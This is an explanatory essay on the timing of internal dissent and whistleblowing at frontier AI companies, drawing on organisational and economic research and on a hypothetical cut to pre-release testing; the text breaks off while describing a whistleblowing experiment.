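# The timing of internal dissent and whistleblowing in AI companies

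## What drift, dissent and a settled decision mean

A handful of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Several have published safety commitments, such as how they will test a model before release or what would make them hold it back. Employees sometimes come to think that their company is moving away from such a commitment, or towards a danger that no commitment covers. Some tell a manager, some resign, a few go to a regulator or a newspaper, and others keep quiet.

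The timing of an objection matters as well as its content. A company can drop a plan much more easily while it is a paragraph in a memo than after a customer has signed a contract. Outsiders mostly hear of objections after a launch, a deal or a resignation, which makes employees look slow to object. They may have been slow, but they may also have objected months earlier to someone who did nothing, or learned of the plan on the same day as everyone else.

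### Voice, silence, dissent and whistleblowing

Dissent means stating disagreement with a decision, plan or direction of one's own organisation, whether or not the listener has the power to change it. Kassing's *Articulating, antagonizing, and displacing* (1997) traces dissent to feeling apart from one's organisation, which starts when an employee notices a gap between how things are and how they should be. The National Communication Association's *It gave everybody a voice*, which describes research on employees who stayed in their jobs during the COVID-19 resignations, sorts dissent by its audience. "Articulated" dissent goes to someone who can resolve the issue, "latent" dissent to co-workers, and "displaced" dissent to people outside work.

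Voice is narrower than dissent. It means raising a concern or suggestion with someone who could act on it, so complaining over lunch to a colleague who can't act on it does not count. Silence means knowingly withholding a concern from people who could act on it, so an engineer who never heard of a release is not being silent about it. *Silence in Organizations* quotes a similar 2001 definition by Pinder and Harlos, in which an employee withholds a genuine evaluation from people she thinks can bring about change. An engineer who tells six colleagues that a release is reckless, but tells no manager, has therefore both dissented and stayed silent.

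Researchers use "voice" in two different ways. *Toward an Integration of Research on Employee Voice* (Wilkinson, Barry and Morrison, 2020) contrasts its meaning in industrial relations and in organisational behaviour. In industrial relations, it means unions, works councils and grievance procedures that protect workers' interests against management's. In organisational behaviour, it means an individual choosing to speak up for the good of the organisation. Dissent at AI companies fits neither tradition neatly. Objectors are often well-paid professionals of the sort that organisational behaviour studies, but that field tends to assume that employees and managers want roughly the same thing, and at AI companies they may disagree about what the company is for. Industrial relations research is useful for its attention to formal procedures, which can require someone to listen and answer when an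 employee dares to speak.

The standard definition of whistleblowing, from Near and Miceli's *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), is disclosure by current or former members of an organisation of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control, to people or organisations that may be able to act. In their account, whistleblowers lack the authority to stop the practice themselves. Other scholars reserved the word for complaints that leave the organisation, but Near and Miceli included internal ones because both kinds challenge the authority structure and nobody had yet shown that they differ in practice. For AI companies, the definition needs to cover danger as well as wrongdoing. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) quotes the 2024 open letter in which current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for a "right to warn". They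 complained that ordinary protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

Most of this vocabulary comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Hirschman asked what people do when a firm, organisation or state they depend on gets worse. They can leave, as when a customer changes brands or an employee resigns, which he called exit. Or they can stay and try to change things, which he called voice. He wrote mainly about customers and members, and later researchers extended the scheme to employees.

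When people can leave easily, they have less reason to go to the trouble of complaining. Hirschman also argued that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses the members who would have complained hardest. But a complaint is more likely to be taken seriously when the person making it could plausibly leave. Loyalty, in his scheme, is the attachment that keeps a member from leaving at once, which gives complaints time to work. However, a loyal member may keep waiting after the moment for leaving or protesting has passed.

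Hirschman's two responses, exit and voice, leave out a third, which is to stay and say nothing. Wilkinson and colleagues note that industrial relations scholars kept exit as the main alternative to voice, while scholars of organisational behaviour replaced it with silence. Both alternatives matter in AI companies. A researcher with offers from rival laboratories can easily find another job, but she may hold company shares worth more than her salary. An employee can also combine exit and voice by resigning and then explaining why in public, and a company can attach a financial penalty to doing so. In May 2024, Bullock and Arnold recount, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms or lose equity that had already vested. The non-disparagement terms barred those who signed from criticising the company, even on the basis of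 facts already public. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the provisions.

### Five stages of a decision

Whether an objection is late depends on how far the decision had progressed when someone raised it. A company decision usually passes through five stages, though the boundaries blur and some decisions skip one. For example, a hypothetical company promises outside testers eight weeks with every new model before release but ends up giving them four.

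| Stage | What happens in the example | What it would cost to turn back |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | A product manager remarks that eight weeks is losing the company sales | Nothing |
| Proposal | A small team writes a memo comparing eight, six and four weeks | Some redrafting |
| Leadership preference | The chief executive tells close colleagues that she favours four | An awkward conversation, and some pride |
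| Commitment | The company promises a customer a delivery date that only four weeks allows, or publishes the new rule | Money, a broken promise or a public climbdown |
| Implementation | The next model goes to the testers for four weeks, and other work fills the time saved | All of that, plus undoing the work built on the new schedule |

A decision is settled when it has become hard to reverse because money, contracts, public statements or reputations depend on it. This normally happens at commitment, but it can happen earlier if an executive has staked her reputation on the plan in front of her peers. Whether a decision is settled does not depend on whether anyone has announced it.

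The announcement usually comes after the decision has settled. A company negotiating with a customer or an investor often owes the other side confidentiality until both have signed. Lawyers want the terms fixed before anyone describes them. Executives worry about leaks, and prefer to present staff with a finished plan because an open question might lead to a public quarrel. Once the company has announced the decision, it is even harder to reverse. An employee who first hears of the new testing rule at a staff meeting and objects within the hour is still late, because she had no access to the decision earlier. Encouraging her to be braver would not solve that. The product manager's deputy is late because she read the memo two months before and kept her doubts to herself.

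Settled decisions reopen when a contract expires, a budget year ends, a policy reaches its scheduled review date, or another model approaches release. At these points the company has to act in order to continue, and stopping is easier than it would have been mid-term, though it may still be hard because customers and staff are used to the arrangement. An objection that came too late for the first contract may be early for the renewal, provided somebody kept a record of it.

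The stages also separate two kinds of procedure. A pre-decision channel records and answers objections before a decision is signed or takes effect, so it works at the proposal or leadership-preference stage. A post-decision channel lets people contest a decision or report a breach afterwards. A whistleblowing hotline is usually a post-decision channel.

### Drift, or learning

Drift is a gradual move away from an organisation's stated commitments or purpose, in steps that each look small. Suppose the invented company cuts its testing from eight weeks to seven, then to six, and reaches four after two years. A critic and the head of testing can both have their facts right and still disagree about what happened. The critic compares the four weeks with the original eight and thinks the company is abandoning its promise. The head of testing compares each step with the one before and thinks the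 company has learned to test faster, because automated checks now find in a day what used to take testers a week.

Near and Miceli wrote that conduct a whistleblower finds illegitimate may seem correct to the "dominant coalition", the group that effectively runs the organisation, either because the two sides apply different decision rules or because one has information the other lacks. If the critic has not seen the results of the automated checks, the company can show them to her. If she has seen them and still thinks outside testers should have eight weeks, because their independence was the point of the promise, more data will not settle the disagreement.

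The original commitment isn't automatically the right standard either. Near and Miceli give the example of firms that used to require employees to buy the firm's products, a rule that stopped being legitimate when employees would no longer accept it. Standards improve, and a promise made early in a fast-moving industry may have been a bad one. Calling a change "drift" therefore doesn't establish that it was wrong. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its published, self-imposed policy on managing catastrophic risk from its models, and that change could be described as either drift or improvement.

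Some evidence can help show which description fits better. A company may have set a tripwire, a condition written down in advance that obliges a person or company to stop, review or speak when it is met. If the invented company had written that it would review the eight weeks once automated checks matched the testers' findings on three models running, anyone could see whether that had happened. Without such a condition, the company gives its reasons only when it makes the change, and it is hard to tell whether it has learned something or is making an excuse. The direction of its revisions also matters, because a company whose revisions always make its commitments cheaper has more to explain than one whose revisions sometimes cost it money.

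### Breaches, changed rules and uncovered directions

People at the invented company could object to three different things. The company might breach its testing rule by releasing a model after three weeks of testing when the rule still requires eight. It might properly amend the rule from eight weeks to four, which an employee might think is a mistake. Or it might start using new models internally for months before releasing them, which would neither break nor change the rule, because the rule mentions only releases.

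Whistleblowing in the classic sense fits cases where a company breaches its policy. Amendments are harder to classify. Near and Miceli limited whistleblowing to objections to illegitimate actions, and treated an attempt to change actions that the organisation has authority to take as some other form of dissidence. An executive who amends a voluntary policy through the set procedure generally has that authority. But Near and Miceli also wrote that illegitimacy is "in the eye of the beholder", so an objector who believes that the company had no right to go back on a public promise will not accept that she is merely offering suggestions. A change of direction that no policy covers is harder still, because the objector has no text to point to.

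Real situations mix the three. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose internal tests show that a new model, with a little manipulation, will plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its employees think anyone could get round, and misrepresents the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold consider it highly uncertain whether any of this is illegal. An employee could object that the misrepresentation is dishonest and perhaps illegal. But she may have no rule to cite against the weak safeguards, which are the more dangerous part.

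The three also differ in when a timely objection is possible. Nobody can report a breach before someone plans or commits it, so a report after the fact may still be prompt. An objection to an amendment does little good once the amendment takes effect. A company may take a direction that no rule covers without anyone deciding on it at any one point. The direction builds up through hiring, budgets and small exceptions, so an employee who waits for a decision to object to may wait until the direction is already set. Counting all late objections together would therefore mix people who reported promptly with people who missed their chance.

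### Who decides, and what employees can see

Executives at a frontier AI company make most decisions about products, budgets and partners. Some companies have a safety committee or a designated officer who reviews a model's risks before release. The board of directors oversees the executives and approves the largest commitments. Some companies also have a body with a public purpose that helps choose the board. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints directors, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company, elects some of them. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so Alphabet has final authority over it. The bodies with the most formal power tend to see a plan late and in summary, often when the executives already favour it. If an objection moves slowly up the hierarchy, it may reach the board only after stopping the plan has become expensive.

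Employees see more of what happens inside an AI company than outsiders do, and they see it sooner. Bullock and Arnold argue that the only people who can identify a given model's risks will often be those who helped build it, and they observed in mid-2025 that the United States mostly did not require pre-release evaluations or outside audits. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a journalist's account of the companies' reporting policies, adds that potentially catastrophic risks could emerge while only the company is using a model, long before its public release. Outsiders also have few ways to learn whether a company is keeping a voluntary promise. Employees can still be wrong, because they may see only part of the situation. Someone on the testing team may know exactly what a model did last week but not know about the contract that explains the hurry or the safeguard that another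 team is adding.

### Two questions

The public record is a poor guide to whether objections come late, because it begins only after internal objections have failed. A journalist who has worked extensively with whistleblowers writes in Transformer that they usually raise a concern informally, generally more than once, and that almost all then try an official channel before they approach the media or legislators. This is one reporter's experience, and it leaves out people who never spoke to a reporter. Still, it means that the date of a newspaper story or an open letter can't be treated as the date of the first objection. A fair test needs three dates: when the employee learned of the plan, when she first told someone able to act, and when the decision settled.

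Objecting earlier may not change the outcome, even though a plan is easier to change at the proposal stage. In *When Voice Matters*, a review that draws on a literature of more than 1,000 studies, Bashshur and Oc call the conventional belief that voice leads to good outcomes for organisations "most certainly an oversimplification", because the effects vary with the outcome measured and with whether one looks at individuals, groups or whole organisations. Executives can hear an objection early and carry on. Early and late objections are also hard to compare, because people may speak up early mainly about plans their managers aren't firmly committed to, which would have been easy to change at any time. And when an early objection does work, the company quietly drops the proposal and nobody outside hears of it, so the case is missing from the record researchers use.

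## Theory: why objections come late

An employee can know about a plan, doubt it, and have a manager who would listen, yet still say nothing until the decision is settled. Economists and sociologists have modelled several reasons why a sensible person might wait, and a former White House official described another from his own experience. The models can't show that these are the reasons employees of AI companies wait, but they help a company that wants to hear objections sooner, because each reason needs a different remedy.

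### Waiting for evidence

Doubts usually begin as hunches. When a product manager at the invented company first suggests shortening outside testing, an engineer may suspect that four weeks of testing will let a dangerous model through, but she can't show it. Months later, when the testers are running out of time, she is nearly certain, but the company has already promised a customer the delivery date.

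An example with invented numbers illustrates how this affects her timing. Suppose that stopping a bad plan is worth 100 in total to everyone affected. The expected public value of speaking is 100 times the chance that she is right, times the chance that speaking changes the outcome. At the proposal stage those chances are 0.55 and 0.40, so the expected public value is 22. The engineer receives only 5% of the benefit, and if she is wrong she suffers a loss K, such as a reputation for crying wolf. Her own expected payoff is 5% of the public value, minus K times the chance that she is wrong.

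| Stage | Chance she is right | Chance that speaking changes the outcome | Expected public value | Her payoff if K = 1 | Her payoff if K = 2 | Her payoff if K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | 0.40 | 0.50 | 20.0 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −0.80 |
| Proposal | 0.55 | 0.40 | 22.0 | 0.65 | 0.20 | −0.25 |
| Leadership preference | 0.70 | 0.25 | 17.5 | 0.58 | 0.28 | −0.03 |
| Commitment | 0.85 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.28 | 0.13 | −0.03 |
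| Implementation | 0.95 | 0.03 | 2.9 | 0.09 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

Everyone affected would like her to speak at the proposal stage. If K is 1, she wants to speak then too. If K is 2, she does better by waiting until the chief executive has a preference, even though her chance of changing the outcome has by then dropped from 0.40 to 0.25. If K is 3, she loses by speaking at any stage, so she keeps quiet. A smaller penalty for being wrong therefore leads her to object earlier, and the company could reduce the penalty by treating a mistaken warning as ordinary work. Giving her a larger share of the benefit would also lead her to object earlier. With 10% instead of 5%, she would speak at the proposal stage even if K were 2.

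An engineer who has known about the plan from the start never does best by waiting until commitment or implementation to object. If she hasn't objected by the time the chief executive has a preference, K is so high that she never will. Waiting for evidence can therefore explain silence and somewhat late objections, but on these numbers it can't explain a protest after the contract is signed. Late access can explain such a protest, because an engineer who first hears of the plan at commitment still gains a little by objecting at once if K is 2.

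The conclusion about K depends on several assumptions, most importantly that only people who turn out to be wrong are punished. If managers punish everyone who objects, right or wrong, every payoff falls by the same amount. The best time for her to speak stays the same, but speaking may no longer be worth it. If K is 2, a flat penalty of 0.30 is enough to silence her at every stage. Lowering K to 1 would still help, because she would then gain 0.35 by speaking at the proposal stage, even after subtracting that penalty. But a flat penalty above 1.10 would silence her even if K were 0.

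In the table, she also has only one chance to speak, whereas a real engineer can ask an awkward question and object two months later. The table also leaves out the possibility that better evidence makes her more persuasive. If her evidence kept the chance of changing the outcome at 0.40 while the chief executive was deciding, the public value at that stage would be 28, and waiting would be right.

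Finally, the table leaves out the harm from false alarms. If dropping a good plan loses as much value as stopping a bad one saves, the public value at the proposal stage falls from 22 to 4, because the engineer is still wrong nearly half the time. At the leadership-preference stage it falls only to 10, so the best moment to object moves later. Managers who complain about premature objections may have something like this in mind, though they can usually check a weak objection before acting on it, which makes false alarms less harmful than assumed here.

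### Waiting for other people

K also depends on how many others object. An engineer who objects alone is easy to label as difficult, but one who objects with 29 others is not. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, worked out what happens when everybody reasons like this. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. His running example was riots, but he meant the model to cover any yes-or-no choice whose drawbacks depend on how many others make it, including strikes. Being one of only a few strikers is dangerous, so he expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it.

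Granovetter's best-known example is a crowd of 100 people in a square, with thresholds running from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 riots unprompted and breaks a window, which prompts the person with a threshold of 1 to join, then the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody else will join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the crowds differ by only one person. Similarly, an open letter with a hundred signatures and a solitary resignation might come from two equally worried workforces.

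Chance and friendships can also change how far the chain runs. Granovetter imagined drawing crowds of 100 at random from a large city with the same even spread of thresholds. In 37% of such crowds nobody has a threshold of 0, so nothing starts. In another 14% one person starts but nobody has a threshold of 1, so nobody follows. Just over half of the crowds therefore end with one rioter or none. Friendships matter because people may give more weight to what their friends do. A person might join only once half the crowd has, but count each friend as two people. If 48 of 100 people have joined, she would normally hold back. But if she has 20 friends in the crowd and 15 of them have joined, she counts 63 out of 120, which is over half, and joins.

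Granovetter was interested in how many people end up acting, but for objections at work it also matters how long they take. When thresholds are evenly spread, as in his example, one person joins per round. If colleagues need a day to react to one another and a decision settles after thirty days, thirty people will have objected in time and seventy will be too late, though all hundred were willing. People also need to see each other object. An engineer who complains privately to her manager has used the proper channel, but a colleague who would object if one other person did may never learn of it.

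According to *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989), many of the other seventy misrepresent their preferences in the meantime. Kuran was trying to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised nearly everyone, including their leaders. In his model, each person has a private preference, which she would express in a secret ballot, and a public preference, which she shows to others. What she shows depends on the rewards and punishments for being known to hold a view, and on her discomfort at misrepresenting herself. How much she values the political outcome doesn't affect her choice, because one person's effect on it is negligible. Kuran called the gap between the two preferences "preference falsification".

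Discontent alone doesn't start a revolt in this model. In one of Kuran's cases, a fifth of the population is as opposed to the government as possible, yet everyone still publicly supports it because nobody gains by being the first to switch. But if people come to expect that more than 15% will openly side with the opposition, the most discontented switch, which persuades the less discontented to follow, until everyone has changed sides. A trivial event can start this process. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, the CIA judged his position very secure.

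Kuran picked his revolutions because they were surprises, so they can't be used to estimate how often a quiet population is hiding opposition. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) tests his model and explores what makes such cascades more or less likely, but only with simulated agents. AI companies also differ from dictatorships because their employees can usually leave. Still, an executive who presents a plan to employees and hears no objections learns very little about what they think of it.

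A public departure can change what people expect of each other. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, claimed that senior people in the industry express fears in private that they tone down for the press, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, publicly replied that Coxon was correct, Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). This single reply doesn't amount to a cascade or show that Hubinger had been waiting for someone else to speak.

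Kuran's model also gives a reason to distrust memories of dissent. As the Shah's fall began to look likely, some of his supporters joined the opposition. People who say after a failed launch that they always had doubts may be revealing what they thought all along, or they may be adopting the view that prevailed. A dated memo from before the launch is better evidence than such recollections.

### Saving influence for later

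Some people stay quiet because they hope to be heard on something more important. James C. Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House between 1961 and 1966, as the United States slid into the Vietnam War. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) wrote that many people inside the government had doubts. He thought they kept quiet because they feared losing their "effectiveness", the mix of training, style and connections that gets an official listened to. An official who objected to everything would soon lose his effectiveness, so he gave way on one issue to be heard on the next. Thomson called this the effectiveness trap. It also kept officials from resigning in protest, since someone who has left can't prevent even a few bad things.

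The reasoning is hard to escape because it is sound for any one decision. Suppose an official has a 20% chance of changing today's decision, which is worth 10, so speaking has an expected gain of 2. But speaking would also use up goodwill and cut his chance of changing a later decision, worth 50, from 20% to 10%. That is an expected loss of 5, so he keeps quiet. When the later decision arrives, he sees another important one after it and makes the same calculation. Drift makes this worse because each step is small and there is nearly always something bigger ahead. He would do better to choose in advance which decision to save his influence for.

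Some officials did speak up, but Thomson thought their colleagues neutralised them by making them comfortable. George Ball, the undersecretary of state, began to express doubts and became the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam. From time to time, the others asked him to make his case. Ball presumably felt he had fought for what was right, his colleagues felt they had given the case against the war a full hearing, and the escalation went on. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson called this the domestication of dissenters, and he included himself, since he had enjoyed being his boss's "favorite dove". Managers also put doubters to work on public relations because they were good at soothing critics. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam* and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

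Domesticated dissent comes early and often, but it may still change nothing. A company could truthfully say that it heard every objection before deciding. The only way to tell whether it seriously considered them is to check whether anybody answered them and whether any plan ever changed.

Saving influence was also risky for the specialists, who might not be invited to later meetings if they held back in the early ones. Thomson wrote that as an issue grew more sensitive and rose through the bureaucracy, overworked senior generalists took it over and shut the specialists out.

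Thomson's essay is one insider's account, written while the war was still going on. He acknowledged that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left sooner. Economists have since shown that even an official who is neither vain nor timid can fall into the trap. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models an adviser and a decision maker who want the same thing, but the decision maker suspects that the adviser may be biased towards one option. An honest adviser who recommends that option will look biased, so she has a reason to recommend something else to protect her credibility. If she cares enough about her reputation, her advice carries no information.

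Suppose managers at the invented company believe that some safety staff will ask for a delay whatever the tests show. An engineer with a good reason for delay may then keep it to herself so that managers will believe her next time. Hard evidence may not solve this problem. Orzach, an economist at MIT, models advisers who hold verifiable facts and notes that sharing them can still make people wonder what sort of person would share them. One solution is for the testing team to promise in advance to report every result, so that nobody can infer anything about an engineer from her decision to report a bad one.

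### A moving baseline

An employee who is willing to object alone and suffer some harm for it can also stay silent because each change is too small to prompt an objection. Suppose the engineer has decided to object to any cut of a quarter or more in outside testing, and the company reduces testing from eight weeks to four by cutting one week at a time. The largest single cut, from five weeks to four, is only a fifth, so the engineer never objects.

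| Change | Cut compared with the previous step | Cut compared with the original eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks to seven | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Seven to six | 14.3% | 25% |
| Six to five | 16.7% | 37.5% |
| Five to four | 20% | 50% |

If she compares each cut only with the level of testing just before it, she never objects, even though testing ends up halved. By the same standard, she would object at the second cut if she compared it with the original level. Experimenters have tested whether people miss gradual change in this way, and the next section covers their results.

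This can happen even if she is paying attention. If she didn't object to seven weeks, she will find it awkward to object to six, because somebody will ask what the difference is. Thomson saw the same problem among decision-makers. He wrote that everyone who takes part in a decision acquires a stake in it, and that the stake grows with each further decision that builds on it. A confident man might change his mind near the bottom of this "ladder of decision", but higher up he would have to repudiate a chain of earlier choices. One step can also create the need for the next. In Vietnam, the military needed more air power to protect its ground forces, and then more ground forces to protect those already there.

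Turnover also shifts the baseline. Thomson described State Department desk officers who inherited a policy, kept it intact for two to four years and handed it on. Similarly, an engineer who joins the invented company when testing takes six weeks will see six weeks as normal. In a company that doubles its staff every year, most employees will never have worked under the original rule.

A tripwire fixes the point of comparison in advance. When testing still took eight weeks, the invented company could have written a rule that any plan to cut it below six must go to the board, with the reasons in writing, a month before taking effect. The cut to five weeks would then trigger a review, even if it looked small compared with the cut to six.

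A rule like this would also help with the other reasons for waiting. The engineer would only have to show that five weeks is less than six, not that five weeks is dangerous, and she could do that as soon as the shorter period is proposed. Her colleagues would all know the limit and know that the others know it. Pointing to a rule probably uses up less goodwill than giving an opinion. Employees can also set tripwires for themselves. Someone who writes down today what would make her object or resign will have something to check herself against in two years, especially if she has shown it to a friend.

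But whoever controls a tripwire can weaken it. The company might lower the limit from six weeks to four a few months before anyone proposes five. It might keep the limit but start counting automated checks as outside testing. Or the board might keep the rule but spend only ten minutes on each review. If the rule is weakened gradually, the baseline shifts with it, and employees who compare each version with the previous one will miss the change, just as they would have missed the cuts.

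A partial remedy is to treat any change to the tripwire as if it had set the tripwire off. The company would have to give its reasons before the new wording takes effect and publish the original alongside it. It could still make the change, and sometimes it should, but employees would hear the reasons while they can still respond. Even then, no wording can keep planners from avoiding the tripwire by stopping at exactly six weeks.

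### When dissent helps, and when to close debate

A company could decide that it is better off with staff who agree, because objections take up time and people who disagree with a plan may carry it out badly. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) models when that is true. In the model, a decision maker chooses a project and an implementer carries it out. Each has a favourite project, and dissent means that the two favourites differ, whether or not anyone says so.

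In the 2005 working-paper version, Landier and colleagues model a choice between two projects, only one of which suits the circumstances. The decision maker receives private information about which one it is, and this information is right more than half the time. The project succeeds only if she picks the right one and the implementer works hard. He works harder if he likes the project, and also if he believes she chose it because of the evidence rather than because it was her favourite.

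An example with invented numbers shows why disagreement can help. Suppose the information is right 70% of the time and points away from the decision maker's favourite project. She gains 2 if her favourite succeeds and 1 if the other project does. The implementer works hard with probability 0.8 on a project he likes and 0.4 on one he doesn't.

If he is certain to share her taste, following the evidence is worth 0.7 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.28 to her, and ordering her favourite is worth 0.3 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.48, so she ignores the evidence. If he is equally likely to favour either project, his chance of working hard averages 0.6 on both. Following the evidence is then worth 0.7 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.42, and ordering her favourite is worth 0.3 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.36. She follows the evidence because she can no longer count on him to be enthusiastic about her favourite.

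Dissent has a drawback in this model, because the implementer is less likely to be working on something he loves. Landier and colleagues conclude that it is still worthwhile when the decision maker knows much more than the implementer about which project is right, since her using that knowledge matters most then. When she knows little more than he does, like-minded people who work hard may do better. They also considered a case in which keeping the status quo is usually, but not always, the right choice. The best arrangement there pairs a leader who dislikes the status quo with implementers who dislike change. By that reasoning, staff who are attached to a company's original commitments can be useful to it even when they irritate its chief executive.

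Nobody in this model objects in time to change a decision. The decision maker doesn't know the implementer's taste when she gives the order, and the order is irreversible, so it is a settled decision in the sense used here. Dissent works because she expects reluctance and chooses more carefully. The model therefore gives more direct support to hiring people who disagree than to any procedure for hearing them. It also assumes that the decision maker has the better information. That fits a contract whose terms only executives have seen, but the people who built and tested a new AI model may know more than she does about what it can do.

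Landier and colleagues' evidence from real firms is suggestive at best. In a companion paper, they found that companies performed better when more of the top executives had joined before the chief executive and so didn't owe her their jobs. They said that this doesn't test the model. The companies might instead have done better because such executives were more willing to warn the board.

The case for closing debate starts from the observation that people argue partly for their own benefit. *Why a Group Needs a Leader* (2007) models a committee whose members make and discuss proposals before either a leader or the majority decides. Letting a leader decide reduces the discussion that members pursue for private advantage, and often leads to better decisions. In the same model, guaranteeing members a right to speak, by having someone other than the leader run the discussion, may also help. Both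 results concern debate before the decision, so they justify letting a leader decide only if the leader hears people out first.

There are practical reasons to stop arguing once a decision has been made. If people can challenge the testing schedule every week, the testers can't plan and the customer can't rely on a date. People who lost the argument may also put less effort into the work while they still hope to reverse the decision. An employee can reasonably accept and help carry out a decision she argued against.

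The "disagree and commit" bargain is only fair to people who had a chance to argue. If an engineer first hears of the four-week rule at the staff meeting that announces it, the company is asking her to commit without having let her disagree. The bargain also has to allow for new facts. The invented company could close debate on the four-week rule for six months, and state in writing that it will reopen the debate sooner if the outside testers report that they ran out of time on two models in a row.

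## Experiments on noticing gradual change and speaking up

Experimenters have studied whether real people behave like the hypothetical engineer who compares each cut in testing only with the last one. The best-known experiments suggested that they do, but one of the two researchers who published them no longer believes the result. Other experiments cover whether people speak up after noticing a problem, and how the person responsible for the plan reacts.

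### Pennies in a jar

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, had volunteers, mostly students, act as auditors. Each volunteer saw 16 pictures of a jar of pennies in turn, each with an estimate of the money in the jar. The volunteer either approved the estimate, by signing a statement that it was accurate to within 10%, or rejected it. The jar always held about $10. For one group, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and jumped to about $14 in the eleventh. For the other group, they rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in the same round. After that, both groups saw identical estimates, so any difference in approvals had to come from the earlier estimates.

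| Study | Participants | Incentive | Approvals of the $14 estimates after a gradual rise | Approvals after a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | A share of each estimate approved, with a risk of a fine | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | The same | 43% | 12% |
| 3, first half | 73 | The same | 56% | 32% |
| 3, second half | 75 | A flat fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct verdict | 19% | 3% |

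Study 1 can't separate people who missed the inflation from people who saw it and signed for the money. An approver earned 4% of any estimate she signed. A computer checked one estimate in ten and fined her $5 if she had signed a bad one. Signing for $14 earned her 56 cents, against an expected fine of 50 cents, so someone who saw the inflation would still gain slightly by signing. Study 4 is the better test because people lost money by missing the inflation. The difference between the groups was smaller there, and in the final round it was about eight people out of 32 against two out of 33.

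Gino and Bazerman also looked for signs that people had failed to notice, rather than noticed and not cared. In Study 2, volunteers made their own estimates in the last four rounds. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, and the others guessed $10.23. In Study 3, the gradual group decided in 5.6 seconds, compared with 7.4 seconds for the others. They also completed fewer word fragments with words about wrongdoing, such as "cheat" for "CH_ _ _".

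Even if the results are taken at face value, familiarity with bad estimates might explain the difference between the groups, whether or not the estimates had risen slowly. By the eleventh round, the gradual group had seen seven estimates that were more than 10% too high, while the sudden group had seen none. In Study 1, approvals in the sudden group climbed from 3% to 37% over the last six rounds, although the estimates had stopped changing. Some of the statistical tests also count several answers from one person as if they came from several people, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The test reported for Study 2 uses 200 observations, but 74 people judging two estimates each would produce only 148, a discrepancy that may be due to a misprint.

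After concerns arose about Gino's research, some of her co-authors set up the Many Co-Authors project to review studies she had led, as Behavioral Scientist's *Amid Uncertainty About Francesca Gino's Research* recounts. In his entry in Many Co-Authors' *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, Bazerman reported that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four of the paper's studies, and that he had never had the raw data or the data needed to reproduce the results. In February 2025 he added that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study, which did not confirm the original results, and that he no longer stood by the paper's claims.

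The percentages in the table are not good evidence, because Bazerman has disowned the paper and has no data for anyone to reanalyse. In his note, he doesn't accuse anyone of inventing data, and one failed replication doesn't prove that people notice gradual change as well as sudden change.

Related experiments don't fill the gap, partly because many of them examine a person's own cheating, while the engineer is watching somebody else. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) reports six experiments in which repeated cheating could turn into continuous cheating. Gradual change made this easier, and drawing people's attention to their own self-interested acts made it harder. Jacobs's *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior* describes four earlier experiments that point the other way, suggesting that people enter corruption abruptly. A test with auditors comes closer to the engineer's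 position. Auditors who evaluated executives' decisions did not react to whether the misconduct had grown step by step, though they saw a higher risk of fraud when the finance chief set a bad tone.

The moving baseline is therefore plausible but lacks solid experimental support. A company can still have other good reasons to set tripwires, but it shouldn't assume that staff who said nothing about a series of small changes failed to notice them.

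### Predicted and actual whistleblowing

An engineer who notices a gradual change still has to act on it. *To defy or not to defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012) compared what people think they would do with what others did in the same position.

A stern, formally dressed experimenter at VU University in Amsterdam asked each student for the names of a few fellow students. He then described a study of sensory deprivation that he claimed to have run in Rome. He said that all six participants had panicked, some had hallucinated, and two had asked to stop but he had refused to let them. He wanted to repeat the study with students, whose brains might be more sensitive. He asked each student to write a message persuading the friends they had named to take part. The message had to be enthusiastic and use at least two words from a list that included "exciting" and "superb", and it could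 not mention the harm.

The experimenter left the student alone for three minutes to think, then moved them to a second room and left for another seven. The second room held a computer, a mailbox and forms from the university's research committee. A student could tick a box on a form and post it to report anonymously that the study broke ethical rules. The experimenter explained afterwards that the sensory deprivation study was made up. The final sample leaves out 11 students who had been suspicious.

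A separate group of 138 students read a detailed description of the situation and predicted what they and the average student would do.

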